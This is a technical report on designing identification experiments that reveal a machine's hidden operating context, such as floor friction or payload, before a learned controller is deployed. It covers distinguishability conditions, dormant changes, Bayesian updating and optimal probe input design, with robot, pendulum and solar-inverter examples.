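# Experiments that identify a system's operating context before a learned controller is deployed

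## Contexts, controllers and trial runs

A robot, a vehicle or an industrial plant often has to work under a handful of distinct external conditions, such as a dry or icy floor, or a light or heavy load. Such a condition is a *context* if it changes how the machine responds and no sensor measures it directly. A *learned controller* is a rule from measurements to actions whose parameters came from data, and parameters that are safe in one context may be unsafe in another. One remedy is to run a short experiment before the learned controller takes over, in which the operator deliberately excites the system, watches the response and infers which context holds.

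In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged to its end. Before each run, they added one of two weights to the tip of the pole, or no weight, chosen at random. The weight changes how the pole falls and therefore how the motor must move to catch it, but the controller cannot choose or measure the weight. It has a photograph, which generally isn't enough to determine an object's mass. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026), a system that estimates mass from images, has the same limitation, because objects of similar shape can differ in their contents and density.

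### The model

Baumann and Schön describe the pendulum, and any system like it, with one equation:

x(k+1) = z(x(k), u(k), c)

The letter k counts time steps. The state x(k) is everything about the machine's motion that affects what happens next. For the pendulum, it is four numbers: the angle and angular velocity of the arm and of the pole. The input u(k) is the command that the controller sends at step k. The context c is a whole number used only as a label, say 1 for no weight, 2 for the first weight and 3 for the second. The rule z turns the present state, input and context into the next state. No formula for z is needed, because the equation only expresses that the same command from the same state leads to a different next state when the weight is different.

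The controller's adjustable parameters are denoted by a. On the pendulum, the controller multiplies each of the four state variables by a gain, and a is the gain on the pole angle (the other three gains are fixed). The reward f(a, c) measures the controller's performance with parameters a in context c. One or more constraint functions g(a, c) encode safety. The task is to find the a that maximizes f(a, c) while keeping every g(a, c) ≥ 0.

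Neither f nor g is known beforehand. The only way to learn their values for some a is to run the machine with that a and take noisy measurements. This formulation comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), where f might be the walking speed of a two-legged robot and g the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run. The paper also includes contexts, such as the flying speed of a quadrotor, but their values were known.

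Since c appears in both f and g, someone who does not know c cannot tell whether a particular value of a is good, or even whether it is allowed. Biedenkapp (2026) gives an extreme toy example in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*. The action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if they differ. An agent that cannot tell the context cannot reliably choose the right action, because each action is perfect in one context and worthless in the other. Real machines are rarely that bad, and Baumann and Schön assume at least one *safe starting controller*, which breaks no constraint in any listed context but may perform very poorly.

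### What counts as a context

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave the idea its standard form in reinforcement learning, as a set of decision problems that share their states and actions but differ in their dynamics and rewards. Their example was a website that does not know a visitor's age or gender. They advise against adding age to the state, because a state changes from step to step while age stays fixed for the whole visit. The enlarged model would split into separate chains with zero probability of moving from one to another, so keeping one small model per context is more efficient. The same distinction applies to the pendulum, where the pole angle changes constantly, partly because of what the controller does, while the weight stays fixed.

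Whether a context counts as fixed depends on the length of the run. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) follows the usual convention, in which a context is sampled once at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end. Biedenkapp describes a robot that steps off a paved path onto the grass to let a pedestrian pass. The friction changes abruptly, then stays roughly constant until the robot steps back. Biedenkapp distinguishes such imposed conditions from those caused by the agent's own behaviour, like a draining battery, but calls both "context". This report uses the word only for imposed conditions.

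Like a context, a random disturbance comes from outside and goes unmeasured, but it does not persist. Sensor noise takes a fresh value at every step and tends to average out, while a context shifts every response in the run in the same way, so repeated trials can reveal it. One could still treat the weight on the pole as a disturbance and build a controller robust enough for the worst case. Baumann and Schön object that this requires a mathematical model of the system and a known bound on the worst case, and that it reduces performance even when both are available.

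A context is harder to distinguish from a continuous parameter, such as exact mass, and the distinction is partly the designer's choice. *LLA-MPPI* (Jung, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) divides the plausible ranges of payload and friction into a grid and treats each grid point as a separate candidate. Baumann and Schön count an external change as a new context only if it alters the dynamics significantly, because they consider it wasteful to learn a new controller for every small variation. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead treats the context as a point in a continuous space that the agent can fully observe.

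Fitting a curve to performance measured at several masses makes sense when mass varies continuously and can be observed, but much less sense when there are only three weights. Three points give little information about the shape of a curve, and the controller cannot obtain intermediate weights to fill the gaps. The values in between are also unnecessary if no such weight will ever be attached. Adding mass as another dimension of the search also requires more computation, which Baumann and Schön mention as a practical concern for safe learning methods. Where the contexts are surfaces, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are arbitrary names, so a curve through them would treat their order as meaningful when it is not.

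The designer wants a label from a short list, the *candidate set*. This is a classification problem, so the quantity to control is the probability of a wrong label. Hallak and colleagues took this approach earlier. Their agent explores for a while, assigns the partial run to one of a small known number of models, and exploits that model for the rest of the run. They point out that recognising the right model matters more when more of the run remains.

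### Measuring, inferring, experimenting

The simplest way to learn the context is to measure it directly, if a suitable sensor exists. A load cell under a tray, for example, measures the load. Often the available sensor measures only something related to the context, and sometimes its readings carry no information about it. Zhou (2026), in *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training*, simulated a gripper that pushes drawers and cabinet joints with different amounts of hidden friction. The camera images before contact were identical across friction levels. The first tenth of a second of touch did not reveal the friction either, because the soft finger pads were still compressing and the joint had not begun to move. For walking robots, *CART* (2026) gives the example of snow over grass, where the ground's appearance is misleading and the robot can identify the terrain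 from its internal sensors only after a foot has landed on it.

The next option, passive inference, uses only data from normal operation. Jung and colleagues do this on a four-legged robot, using a bank of simulators that each have a different payload, friction or disabled leg. At every step, each simulator predicts the robot's next state. The controller plans with the simulator whose recent predictions were best, with a bias against switching when there is little evidence. Across four simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 97.5% of the time, against 98.5% for a version given the true model and 74% for the strongest competing method. Knowing the true model added only one percentage point, so a deliberate experiment would have helped little on those tasks.

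Normal operation, however, may not reveal the property that needs to be identified. Jung and colleagues note that friction can be observed only when a contact bears sideways force, and that the mass of a box can't be observed while it stands still and nothing touches it. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, describe two systems with two inputs each, identical except that the second input works at half strength in one of them. If the normal controller never uses the second input, both models predict exactly the same measurements, and collecting more data doesn't help tell them apart. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) warns that feedback control can also make a faulty system's records look normal.

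An *identification experiment*, or *probe*, is a run carried out to learn which context holds rather than to perform the task. The closest established practice is active fault diagnosis, which *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) defines by the use of a test signal added solely to detect faults. Kong and colleagues give the everyday example of lightly tapping the brakes.

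In *Nudge Before You Push*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for a patrol robot that finds boxes in its way. The robot may clear boxes of up to 3 kg, and only human operators may move heavier ones, but the boxes look alike. So the robot's arm moves up to the box, pushes it 4 to 7 cm and measures the force at its fingertip, all in about 2.6 seconds. In simulated patrols, policies that relied on appearance or just tried to push authorised 55.5% of the heavy boxes. The rate of weight-limit violations was 2.9% when the robot used force readings from a nudge and 4.3% when it watched the nudge through its camera alone.

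On the real robot, a simple force threshold gave the right decision for 15 of 20 new boxes. The errors probably arose because resistance to a push depends on weight multiplied by friction, so a light box on a rough floor can feel like a heavier one on a smooth floor. A probe can therefore give weak or ambiguous evidence about the context. Li and colleagues think that unknown friction limits their accuracy in simulation more than any weakness in the learned model does.

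### A braking robot

A floor robot that has to brake on dry, wet or icy ground can illustrate how to count evidence. The example and its numbers are invented, but slippery ground can be a real problem for learned controllers. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), researchers tested two learned walking controllers on carpet and on a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice. The two performed similarly on carpet. On the sheet, the robot slipped with both when it walked backward, even though one had been trained on a range of friction values.

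The invented robot applies a brake pulse of size u and measures its deceleration y:

y = b u + noise

The coefficient b measures how well the ground grips. It is 1.0 on dry ground, 0.8 on wet ground and 0.3 on ice. In every context, the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, in arbitrary units.

Suppose the robot brakes once with u = 1 and measures y = 0.4. The *likelihood* of a context is how probable that context makes the reading; for a continuous reading it is the height of the context's bell curve at 0.4. It is not the probability that the context holds, and the three likelihoods need not add up to one. To get from likelihoods to probabilities one needs a starting point, the *belief*, which assigns each context a probability before the trial. Bayes' rule then says:

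new belief = old belief × likelihood ÷ total

where the total is the sum of the products over all contexts, so that the new beliefs add up to one. Kong and colleagues use the same update over a finite list of fault models. With equal beliefs at the start, the single pulse gives this:

| Context | Expected response | Likelihood of y = 0.4 | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
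| Wet | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ice | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Ice is now the most likely surface, but only by a small margin. The result also depends on the starting belief. If the robot works in a warehouse where the designer initially assigns 70% to dry, 28% to wet and 2% to ice, the same reading raises ice to only about 3.5%, and dry is still the most likely at 60%.

That reading was only one draw, and judging the pulse as an experiment requires knowing how much evidence it gives on average. The natural measure of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. For ice against dry, the reading of 0.4 gives ln(0.78/0.39), or about 0.7 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average of this quantity over many trials in the true context. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains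 the divergence in terms of the wrong model, which gives the data a lower average likelihood the further they depart from its predictions.

For two normal distributions with the same variance the average has a simple form, which Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, derive as a special case of a more general formula. It is the squared difference between the means, divided by twice the variance. For the brake pulse, this becomes:

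KL divergence per pulse = (difference in b × u)² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)

At u = 1 the divergence is 0.08 nats for dry against wet, 0.5 for wet against ice and 0.98 for dry against ice. A divergence of 0.98 nats corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the odds in favour of the true context, and 0.08 nats to a factor of only 1.08. The divergence generally depends on which of the two contexts is the true one, but not in the braking example, because the noise is the same on every surface.

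Samandar and colleagues stress that this number is an average, not a measure of how often a single trial will favour the wrong context. For the braking robot, a pulse favours dry over ice whenever the reading is above 0.65, halfway between the two expected responses, and on ice this happens 24% of the time. The error rate between wet and ice is 31%. On dry ground, a single pulse favours wet over dry 42% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

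## When two contexts can be told apart

Two contexts are *distinguishable* under an input if their responses to that input have different probability distributions. Their *separation* is the size of this difference, measured by the KL divergence. A brake pulse of size 1 separates dry ground from wet only slightly, but repeating it adds evidence. With a pulse of size 0, the robot does not brake and the reading is pure noise on every surface, so the distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. No amount of data or analysis can then tell the contexts apart, because any given record is equally likely in both.

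The definition depends on the input, so two contexts may be distinguishable under every input, under some inputs or under none.

### Every input, some input, no input

Control theorists have worked out these grades most fully for linear systems, which have the form

dx/dt = A x + B u

y = C x + G u

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u is a list of m inputs, and y is a list of k sensor readings. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs affect it, and C and G what the sensors read. Each context has its own four matrices. Without noise, each distribution is a single trajectory, so the contexts can be told apart when their outputs differ.

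The strictest grade comes from Lou (2011), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Distinguishability of Linear Control Systems*. Two systems are distinguishable in this sense if their outputs never coincide over a time interval, whatever the input and whatever the two starting states. The only exception is the trivial case in which all three are zero. The two starting states may differ because an observer who sees only y may not know where the system began, and a different start could make up for a difference in the dynamics. Lou's test uses one matrix built from both systems:

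[ C1, −C2, G1 − G2 ]

[ A1 − λI, 0, B1 ]

[ 0, A2 − λI, B2 ]

The systems are distinguishable if and only if the columns of this matrix are linearly independent for every complex number λ. Each λ can be checked separately because the proof shows that if the outputs can coincide at all, they can coincide under an input proportional to e^(λt) for some λ, which covers constants, exponentials and sine waves. The length of the interval makes no difference. The matrix has 2n + k rows and 2n + m columns, so the condition always fails when there are fewer sensors than inputs. The simple braking robot meets this strict condition, but only because its model has no state and any non-zero pulse gives different average readings on any two of its surfaces.

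Someone who can choose the input needs much less. Fiore, De Santis and Di Benedetto (2017), in *Secure Mode Distinguishability for Switching Systems Subject to Sparse Attacks*, restate an earlier result by De Santis for systems that move in discrete steps and have no G. It concerns *generic* inputs, which means that an arbitrarily small change turns any exceptional input into an ordinary one. Two systems are distinguishable under generic inputs, for all starting states, if and only if

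C1 A1^j B1 ≠ C2 A2^j B2 for some j from 0 to 2n − 2.

Each side is the output that a unit pulse causes j + 1 steps later. A designer can therefore tell the two contexts apart by comparing their responses to a pulse, and a difference in any of the first 2n − 1 terms is enough. If all the terms agree, any input u adds the same amount to both outputs, so only the starting state can reveal a difference.

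In noise-free linear systems, if some input can reveal the context, almost any input can. Fiore and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which the outputs must still differ even if an attacker falsifies a limited number of sensors and actuators.

### Which direction to excite

Suppose now that both contexts begin from the same known state x0, receive the same input, and have sensors that measure the whole state. Their trajectories are identical exactly when

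(A1 − A2) x(t) + (B1 − B2) u(t) = 0 at every time t.

The left side is the difference between the two rates of change at the same state. One trajectory solves both equations as long as this difference is zero, and the trajectories separate as soon as it becomes nonzero.

Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, found every pair (A, B) that is consistent with a given experiment. Motion can enter the system only through the starting state and the columns of B, and A then spreads it. The *visible subspace* consists of all combinations of

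x0, B, A x0, A B, …, A^(n−1) x0, A^(n−1) B

and the trajectory never leaves it, however elaborate the input. Let k now be the number of dimensions of this subspace. If the input is rich enough (no fixed linear relation holds between it and its first k derivatives), another pair gives the same trajectory if and only if it has the same B and the same A within the visible subspace. Outside it, A can be anything, which leaves n(n − k) numbers undetermined.

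The floor robot can illustrate this with a second invented model, in which the state is its forward speed and its sideways speed. Braking acts only on the forward speed. Two floors have the same forward grip, but a sideways slip dies away at rate 3 on one and at rate 0.5 on the other:

A1 = diag(−1, −3), A2 = diag(−1, −0.5), B = (1, 0)

If the robot starts by moving straight ahead, at (2, 0), its sideways speed stays zero. The two floors then give identical trajectories under every braking pattern, although the robot may skid on one of them at the first sharp turn. If it starts with a small slip, at (2, 0.5), its sideways speed after one second is 0.02 on the first floor and 0.30 on the second.

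To find such a blind direction in general, Ulusarslan and colleagues look for a vector w with

wᵀA = λwᵀ, wᵀB = 0 and wᵀx0 = 0.

Suppose there is a direction w such that the state's component along w starts at zero, evolves by itself, and is never affected by the input. Then the experiment cannot identify the whole system. In the example, w is the sideways direction, and either starting with some slip or using an actuator that pushes sideways solves the problem. Telling two listed contexts apart is easier than identifying a whole system, because it only requires that A1 differ from A2 somewhere in the visible subspace, or that B1 differ from B2.

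In their simulations of sparse systems, in which most state variables do not affect each other directly, identifiability depended heavily on the starting state. With a rich input, 27% of cases were identifiable when each entry of the starting state had a one-in-four chance of being non-zero, and all were identifiable when every entry was non-zero. They also ran four standard identification methods on noise-free data. Three of them recovered the visible part almost exactly but returned a wrong model of the whole, so a good fit to the recorded trajectory does not show that the model is correct.

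### Noise and imperfect models

Designers rarely have exact matrices for each context, but they do have recordings. *Data-driven mode detection and stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (Eising, Liu and colleagues, 2023) represents each mode, or context, by the set of all linear systems that could have produced its recording. New data rule out a context when no system in its set could have produced them. Without noise, n + m well-chosen inputs always leave exactly one context, provided that every mode is controllable and no single system fits the recordings of two modes. Usually far fewer inputs are enough, because the procedure can stop while many systems remain possible, as long as they all belong to the same context.

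With noise of size at most q, the input has to be strong enough. Let Zi be the best estimate of the combined matrix [A B] in context i, and ri a bound on the error of that estimate. At state x, an input u is certain to rule out at least one of contexts i and j if

‖(Zi − Zj)(x, u)‖ > (ri + rj) ‖(x, u)‖ + 2q

The left side is the predicted difference between the two contexts' responses. It has to exceed the uncertainty of both models plus the worst noise in each direction.

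For the brake pulse, (x, u) reduces to u and Z to the grip coefficient b. Here we replace the robot's normal noise with an error that never exceeds 0.5. If the designer knows b exactly for both dry and wet ground, one pulse is certain to tell them apart when 0.2u > 1, so u must be above 5. If each b could be off by 0.05, u must be above 10. If each could be off by 0.1, no pulse is strong enough to guarantee separation, because the uncertainty grows as fast as the signal. Better recordings would then help by reducing the uncertainty in b.

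This kind of certainty depends on the noise being bounded. With the normally distributed noise of the original example, any non-zero pulse separates the contexts only partly.

Noise also makes the length of the experiment important. Engineers call two models *T-distinguishable* if T steps are enough to rule out one of them for any noise within its bounds. In *Data-Driven Model Discrimination of Switched Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Inference*, Jin, Baharisangari and colleagues (2023) search for such a T when the models come from data. They also use rules about the order in which a system may change modes, and found that combining these rules with the dynamics can separate candidate models considerably faster.

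### Dormant changes

So far we have assumed that the input can be chosen freely. In normal operation the current controller chooses it, and some differences between contexts may then be undetectable. A change is *dormant* if it does not alter the distribution of trajectories under the current controller. The term comes from *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026), a study of actuator faults that stay hidden until a new task needs the faulty part.

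An unused actuator is the obvious case, but a change can also be dormant while the controller works hard. Suppose that the floor robot's speed v follows

v(k+1) = a v(k) − b u(k) + random disturbance

where b is 1.0 on dry ground and 0.8 on wet ground, as before. The new coefficient a is 1.0 on dry ground and 0.9 on wet, where water drags on the wheels. The present controller brakes in proportion to speed, with u = 0.5v. On dry ground the robot keeps 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 of its speed at each step. On wet ground it keeps 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The weaker brakes and the extra drag cancel exactly. Now let a new controller brake twice as hard, with u = v. On dry ground the robot stops in one step, apart from the disturbance, while on wet ground it still has a tenth of its speed.

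More data from the old controller cannot distinguish the two contexts. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each command given the state and of each next state given the state and the command. The command probabilities depend only on the controller. The next-state probabilities differ between contexts only when u ≠ 0.5v, and the old controller never produces such a command. Every trajectory it produces therefore has the same probability in both contexts. Nguyen and Huynh point out that every statistic computed from such data then has the same expected value in both.

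Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of dry and wet by the same number at every step. If the robot initially assigns probabilities of 70% to dry, 28% to wet and 2% to ice, it will soon rule out ice, where it would keep 85% of its speed at each step (a = 1.0 and b = 0.3). But the odds of dry against wet will stay at 2.5 to 1 for as long as the controller runs.

Such exact cancellation is rare. In *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, Battistelli and Tesi (2015) call a controller *discerning* if two contexts can never produce the same record of inputs and outputs while it runs. A controller is discerning if the two controlled systems share no characteristic roots, which set how fast the motion decays or grows. In the example, both roots equal 0.5. Two systems share a root only when a certain polynomial in the controller's settings equals zero, and a polynomial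 that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a vanishingly small set. So, under mild conditions, almost every linear controller is discerning when the list of contexts is finite. For a continuous range of contexts with M dimensions, Battistelli and Tesi prove that switching among 2M + 1 controllers is generally enough.

This result suggests that a test signal is often unnecessary. Battistelli and Tesi prefer to avoid one because it pushes the system away from its desired behaviour. But the "almost every" claim only rules out exact equality, and the difference between the contexts can still be very small. If the robot brakes with u = 0.51v, it keeps 0.490 of its speed on dry ground and 0.492 on wet. At a speed of 1, with a disturbance as large as the noise in the first example, one step gives 0.000008 nats of evidence on average, so a single nat would take about 125,000 such steps.

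Systems that start at rest are also an exception. A parked robot has v = 0, so any controller that brakes in proportion to speed does nothing. Without disturbances, the record shows no motion in any context, and the contexts can't be told apart until something else moves the robot.

### Solar inverters and the lost grid

Grid-connected solar inverters face a dormant change in everyday service, where the hidden context is whether the grid is still connected. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current and feeds it into the grid, which holds the voltage and frequency steady. If the utility disconnects the line, the panels may keep supplying nearby buildings as an *island*. Line workers may then mistake a live wire for a dead one, and if the grid reconnects out of step with the island, it can damage equipment.

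The simplest protection shuts the inverter down when the voltage or frequency leaves a permitted band. Suppose the inverter delivers constant power P and the local load is a plain resistance that draws power L at normal voltage. While the grid is connected, it supplies or absorbs the difference. If the grid is disconnected, the voltage settles at √(P/L) times its normal value, where the load uses P, so it does not change if P = L. With a permitted band of 88% to 110% of normal voltage, the inverter would not detect the loss of the grid whenever generation was between 77% and 121% of the load.

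The frequency behaves similarly but depends on *reactive power*, which coils and capacitors store and return in each cycle. The island goes unnoticed only if both kinds of power are close to balance. The range of imbalances that triggers neither limit is the *non-detection zone*. Only an exact match is strictly dormant. Elsewhere in the zone, the readings shift, but too little to cross a limit. Tighter limits would shut inverters down during the ordinary fluctuations of a healthy grid.

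Many inverters therefore experiment by pushing the frequency or phase of their own current slightly off its present value. A connected grid holds the frequency in place, so the push has almost no effect. In an island, nothing holds the frequency, so it moves, and the inverter reinforces the movement until the frequency crosses a limit. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting such equipment in North America, gives the inverter two seconds to shut down after an island forms. The grid can disappear at any time, so a test before deployment would be no use, and the inverter keeps testing for as long as it runs.

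### Contexts defined by a margin

Under the inverter's voltage limits, every small deviation counts as normal. Baumann and Schön similarly allow for small differences when they define a context. They use the *maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)*, a distance between two probability distributions that one can estimate from samples without a model. Two external conditions count as different contexts only if, with unlimited data, the squared MMD between their responses would exceed a margin η.

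A statistical test can show that two sets of data come from different distributions. If it finds no difference, the distributions may still differ by less than the data can resolve, and no finite amount of data can rule this out. The definition avoids this problem by requiring any two contexts to differ by at least η. Once there is enough data to resolve a difference of η, the test can limit both the chance of missing a change of context and the chance of reporting one that did not happen.

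But the margin η is only partly a judgment about what matters, because in the guarantee it also depends on the number of samples and the accepted error level. A shorter experiment needs a larger margin, so whether two pendulum weights formally count as different contexts can depend on the length of the recording. For one pair of weights, the recordings were too short for the guarantee to apply, but the method still identified the weight correctly every time.

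More seriously, η measures the response during the test, while safety depends on what the learned controller does afterwards. We can see this by adding a damp floor with b = 0.95 to the first braking model. A pulse of size 1 separates dry from damp by 0.005 nats, a sixteenth of the already small figure for dry and wet, so a designer could easily treat dry and damp as one context. From a speed of 2, steady braking with u = 1 stops the robot after 2.00 units of distance on dry ground and 2.11 on damp ground. If the learned controller, tuned on dry ground, starts to brake 2.05 units before an obstacle, the robot stops just short of it on the dry floor but hits it on the damp one. A controller that starts to brake 10 units away is safe even on ice, where the robot needs 6.7 units to stop, although ice gives by far the largest difference in response.

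A dormant change is the extreme case. Under the controller u = 0.5v, the MMD between dry and wet ground is zero, so the two would count as one context for any η. Baumann and Schön add a test signal to their safe starting controller, which would make the MMD nonzero here, but the size of the difference would still depend on the signal.

Eising and colleagues also need their contexts to be well separated, but they check this on the recordings beforehand. If one system fits the recordings of two modes, the check fails and the designer knows that the data do not support two labels. A definition that merges conditions silently gives no such warning, but the check still tests responses, not safety. Merging two conditions only if the same controller satisfies the constraint g ≥ 0 in both would address safety directly. However, g is unknown at the start, and learning it separately for every small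 variation is the work that the margin was meant to avoid. A compromise that takes less work is to keep η and make the learned controller leave enough room for the worst condition within each merged context. For dry and damp ground, that means starting to brake at least 2.11 units from the obstacle, provided the designer knows that b never falls below 0.95.

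## Choosing the input signal for an experiment

How well an experiment separates the possible contexts depends on its input signal. One aim in choosing the input is to gain as much information as possible on average, given the current belief about the contexts. Another is to guarantee that the recording will fit only one context on the list, even under the worst-case disturbances. These aims can lead to different inputs. Statistics and machine learning mostly pursue average information, while fault diagnosis has worked more on the guarantee.

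### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty about a list of contexts is the *entropy* of the belief:

H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)

Here p1, p2 and so on are the current probabilities of the contexts. The entropy is zero when one context has probability 1 and highest when all are equally likely. For three contexts, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

A trial changes the belief and therefore the entropy. Nobody knows the reading in advance, so the designer averages over all possible readings, weighting each by its probability under the current belief. The *expected information gain* of an input u is

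gain(u) = H(belief now) − average over readings y of H(belief after y)

For the floor robot with equal beliefs, a brake pulse of size 1 has an expected gain of 0.15 nats, and a pulse of size 2 has a gain of 0.42. With the warehouse beliefs (70% dry, 28% wet, 2% ice), the gain from a pulse of size 1 is only 0.03 nats. The gain is smaller because the initial uncertainty is lower (0.68 nats) and is mostly between dry and wet, which the pulse barely separates.

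The gain is never negative on average, but a single reading can increase the uncertainty. In the warehouse, a reading of 0.4 raises the entropy from 0.68 to 0.79 nats.

A test with a high expected gain can also fail to distinguish a particular pair of contexts. Suppose the robot had another test that detects ice with certainty but gives the same response on dry and wet ground. If the robot considers the three contexts equally likely, the test's expected gain is 0.64 nats, more than a pulse of size 2 provides, but repeating it would never distinguish dry ground from wet.

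### Planning a probe with a learned model

For a single brake pulse, the designer can calculate the gain for every pulse size and pick the best. The choice is harder when each input also moves the machine, because an early input may be useful only for the state it leaves the machine in. The designer then has to compare whole sequences of inputs.

Achterhold and Stueckler (2021), in *Explore the Context*, chose input signals without writing equations for the system. They first simulated many systems with different hidden properties under random inputs and trained two neural networks on the recordings. One, the *context encoder*, takes any set of observed transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and returns a normal distribution over a few hidden variables that represent the context. The other predicts future states from the present state, a sequence of actions and one set of values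 for the hidden variables.

To plan a probe for a new system, their algorithm scores a candidate sequence of actions as follows:

1. Draw a possible context from the current belief.
2. Use the prediction network to imagine the trajectory that the actions would cause in that context.
3. Add the imagined transitions to the real ones collected so far, pass them all to the context encoder, and calculate the entropy of the belief that comes out.
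4. Repeat with other draws, average the entropies, and subtract the average from the present entropy.

The result is an estimate of the expected information gain. The search for a good sequence used the *cross-entropy method*, which tries many random sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats. The machine can then carry out the whole sequence, or it can carry out only the first action, record what happens and plan again. Replanning takes more computation but uses each observation as soon as it arrives.

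The first test used a toy system whose hidden property was the strength of the actuator. Inputs ranged from −2 to 2. In one version, only inputs smaller than 1 in magnitude had any effect, and in the other, only inputs larger than 1 did. Inputs that had no effect carried no information about the actuator's strength. The context encoder's entropy stayed high after an uninformative input and fell after an informative one. On 50 new systems, models given one to three planned transitions predicted later motion much better than models given random ones. A random input is uninformative half the time, so one in eight random three-step probes contains no information about the actuator's strength. Replanning did not help, because a single informative input is enough.

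The pendulum test required more planning. Each quadrant of the circle had its own hidden setting, which multiplied the motor's torque by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and could reverse its direction. The pole started almost straight down, and the motor was too weak to lift it directly. In 30 steps of random input, the pole never left the lower two quadrants, so the recording contained no data on the upper two. The planned probe swung the pole back and forth until it had passed through all four. This swing-up resulted from the search for lower entropy, without being programmed or rewarded.

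Achterhold and Stueckler measured the benefit on 3,000 test rollouts (50 pendulums, 20 rollouts each, with three separately trained models). Planned probes gave lower prediction errors than random ones, and replanning after each step did better than following a fixed plan. They then used the models to swing the pendulum upright. This worked about as well after a planned probe as with a correct model of the pendulum, but significantly worse after a random probe. In another test, a car in a valley of unknown shape explored more of the terrain when its probe was planned.

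None of this guarantees finding the right context. The search lowers the entropy of a belief that a neural network produces, and a low-entropy belief can still be wrong. Achterhold and Stueckler also built the encoder so that extra data can never increase its uncertainty. This suits many measurement problems and slightly reduced the errors on the pendulum. But a correct belief over a list of contexts should sometimes become less certain with new data, as in the warehouse. Their method also assumes that the new system belongs to the family in the training data.

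### Inputs that separate every pair

Engineers who diagnose faults often need a *separating input*, under which no possible recording fits two models on the list, rather than an input that only works well on average. When they add such a signal to the normal input of a running machine, they call it an *auxiliary signal*. There may be many separating inputs, so the design problem is to find the one that minimizes a chosen quantity, such as energy use, discomfort or disturbance to normal work.

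Ding, Harirchi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Input Design for Affine Model Discrimination with Applications in Intention-Aware Vehicles*, state the problem for linear models with constant offsets. The starting state, the noise and any inputs outside the designer's control can take any values within known bounds. With z1(k) and z2(k) as the sensor readings in two contexts at time k, the task is:

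minimize the cost of u,

such that for every pair of contexts and all allowed disturbances, there is a time k with |z1(k) − z2(k)| ≥ ε

The small number ε is the gap that counts as a visible difference.

The floor robot needed a pulse above 5 to separate dry from wet ground with certainty when its error never exceeded 0.5. Repeating a smaller pulse doesn't provide that certainty. With a pulse of 4, the expected readings are 4.0 on dry ground and 3.2 on wet, but an error of −0.4 on dry ground or +0.4 on wet would make the reading 3.6, and the same error could occur every time. A design for the worst case can't rely on errors averaging out, so it may need much stronger inputs than a design for the average case.

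The order of "for all disturbances" and "there is a time" matters a lot. In the condition above, the time at which the contexts separate may depend on the disturbance. Putting "there is a time" first makes the problem easier to solve, but one fixed time must then work for every disturbance. Any input that meets this stricter condition still separates the contexts, but it may be far from optimal.

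An experiment can use a smaller pulse if the designer does not have to choose beforehand which reading will distinguish the contexts. Suppose a robot takes two readings after a pulse to identify which of two surfaces it is on. The difference between the surfaces is s + e in the first reading and s − e in the second, where s grows with the pulse and e is a disturbance between −1 and 1. A difference of 0.1 in either reading is enough to tell the surfaces apart. Whatever e is, at least one of the differences is s or more, so s = 0.1 suffices. If the designer has to commit to one reading beforehand, the disturbance can reduce that difference by up to 1, so s must be 1.1.

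Ding and colleagues solve the exact version as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the disturbances that make two contexts look most alike for a given input. The outer problem is to find the input with the lowest objective value that still leaves a gap of ε between the contexts under those disturbances. They then replace the inner problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy, which gives a single problem that standard software can solve.

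They compared the exact design with the conservative version, which four of the five authors had published earlier, on five models over two time steps. The exact design had an objective value of 0.074 (lower is better) and took 75 seconds to compute, while the conservative one had a value of 1.359 and took 1.6 seconds. Skipping pairs of models that any allowed input would separate cut the exact computation to 37 seconds. When they restricted the input to a quarter of its original range, the conservative method found no solution, while the exact method found the same one as before. An engineer using the conservative version could therefore miss a gentle, safe probe and conclude that none exists.

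Their main application is driving, where the hidden context is whether another driver is inattentive, cautious or malicious. At an intersection, the controlled car brakes in a planned way, and the other car's speed shows whether its driver is ignoring the controlled car, stopping for it or trying to hit it. The exact design again needed far less input (3.4 against 13.1). In a lane change, the conservative design moved the car toward the other lane at the maximum sideways speed for the whole test, which Ding and colleagues call "very aggressive and dangerous". The exact design used shorter and slower nudges. These were simulations that used simple formulas for each type of driver, and the guarantee holds only for drivers who follow those formulas.

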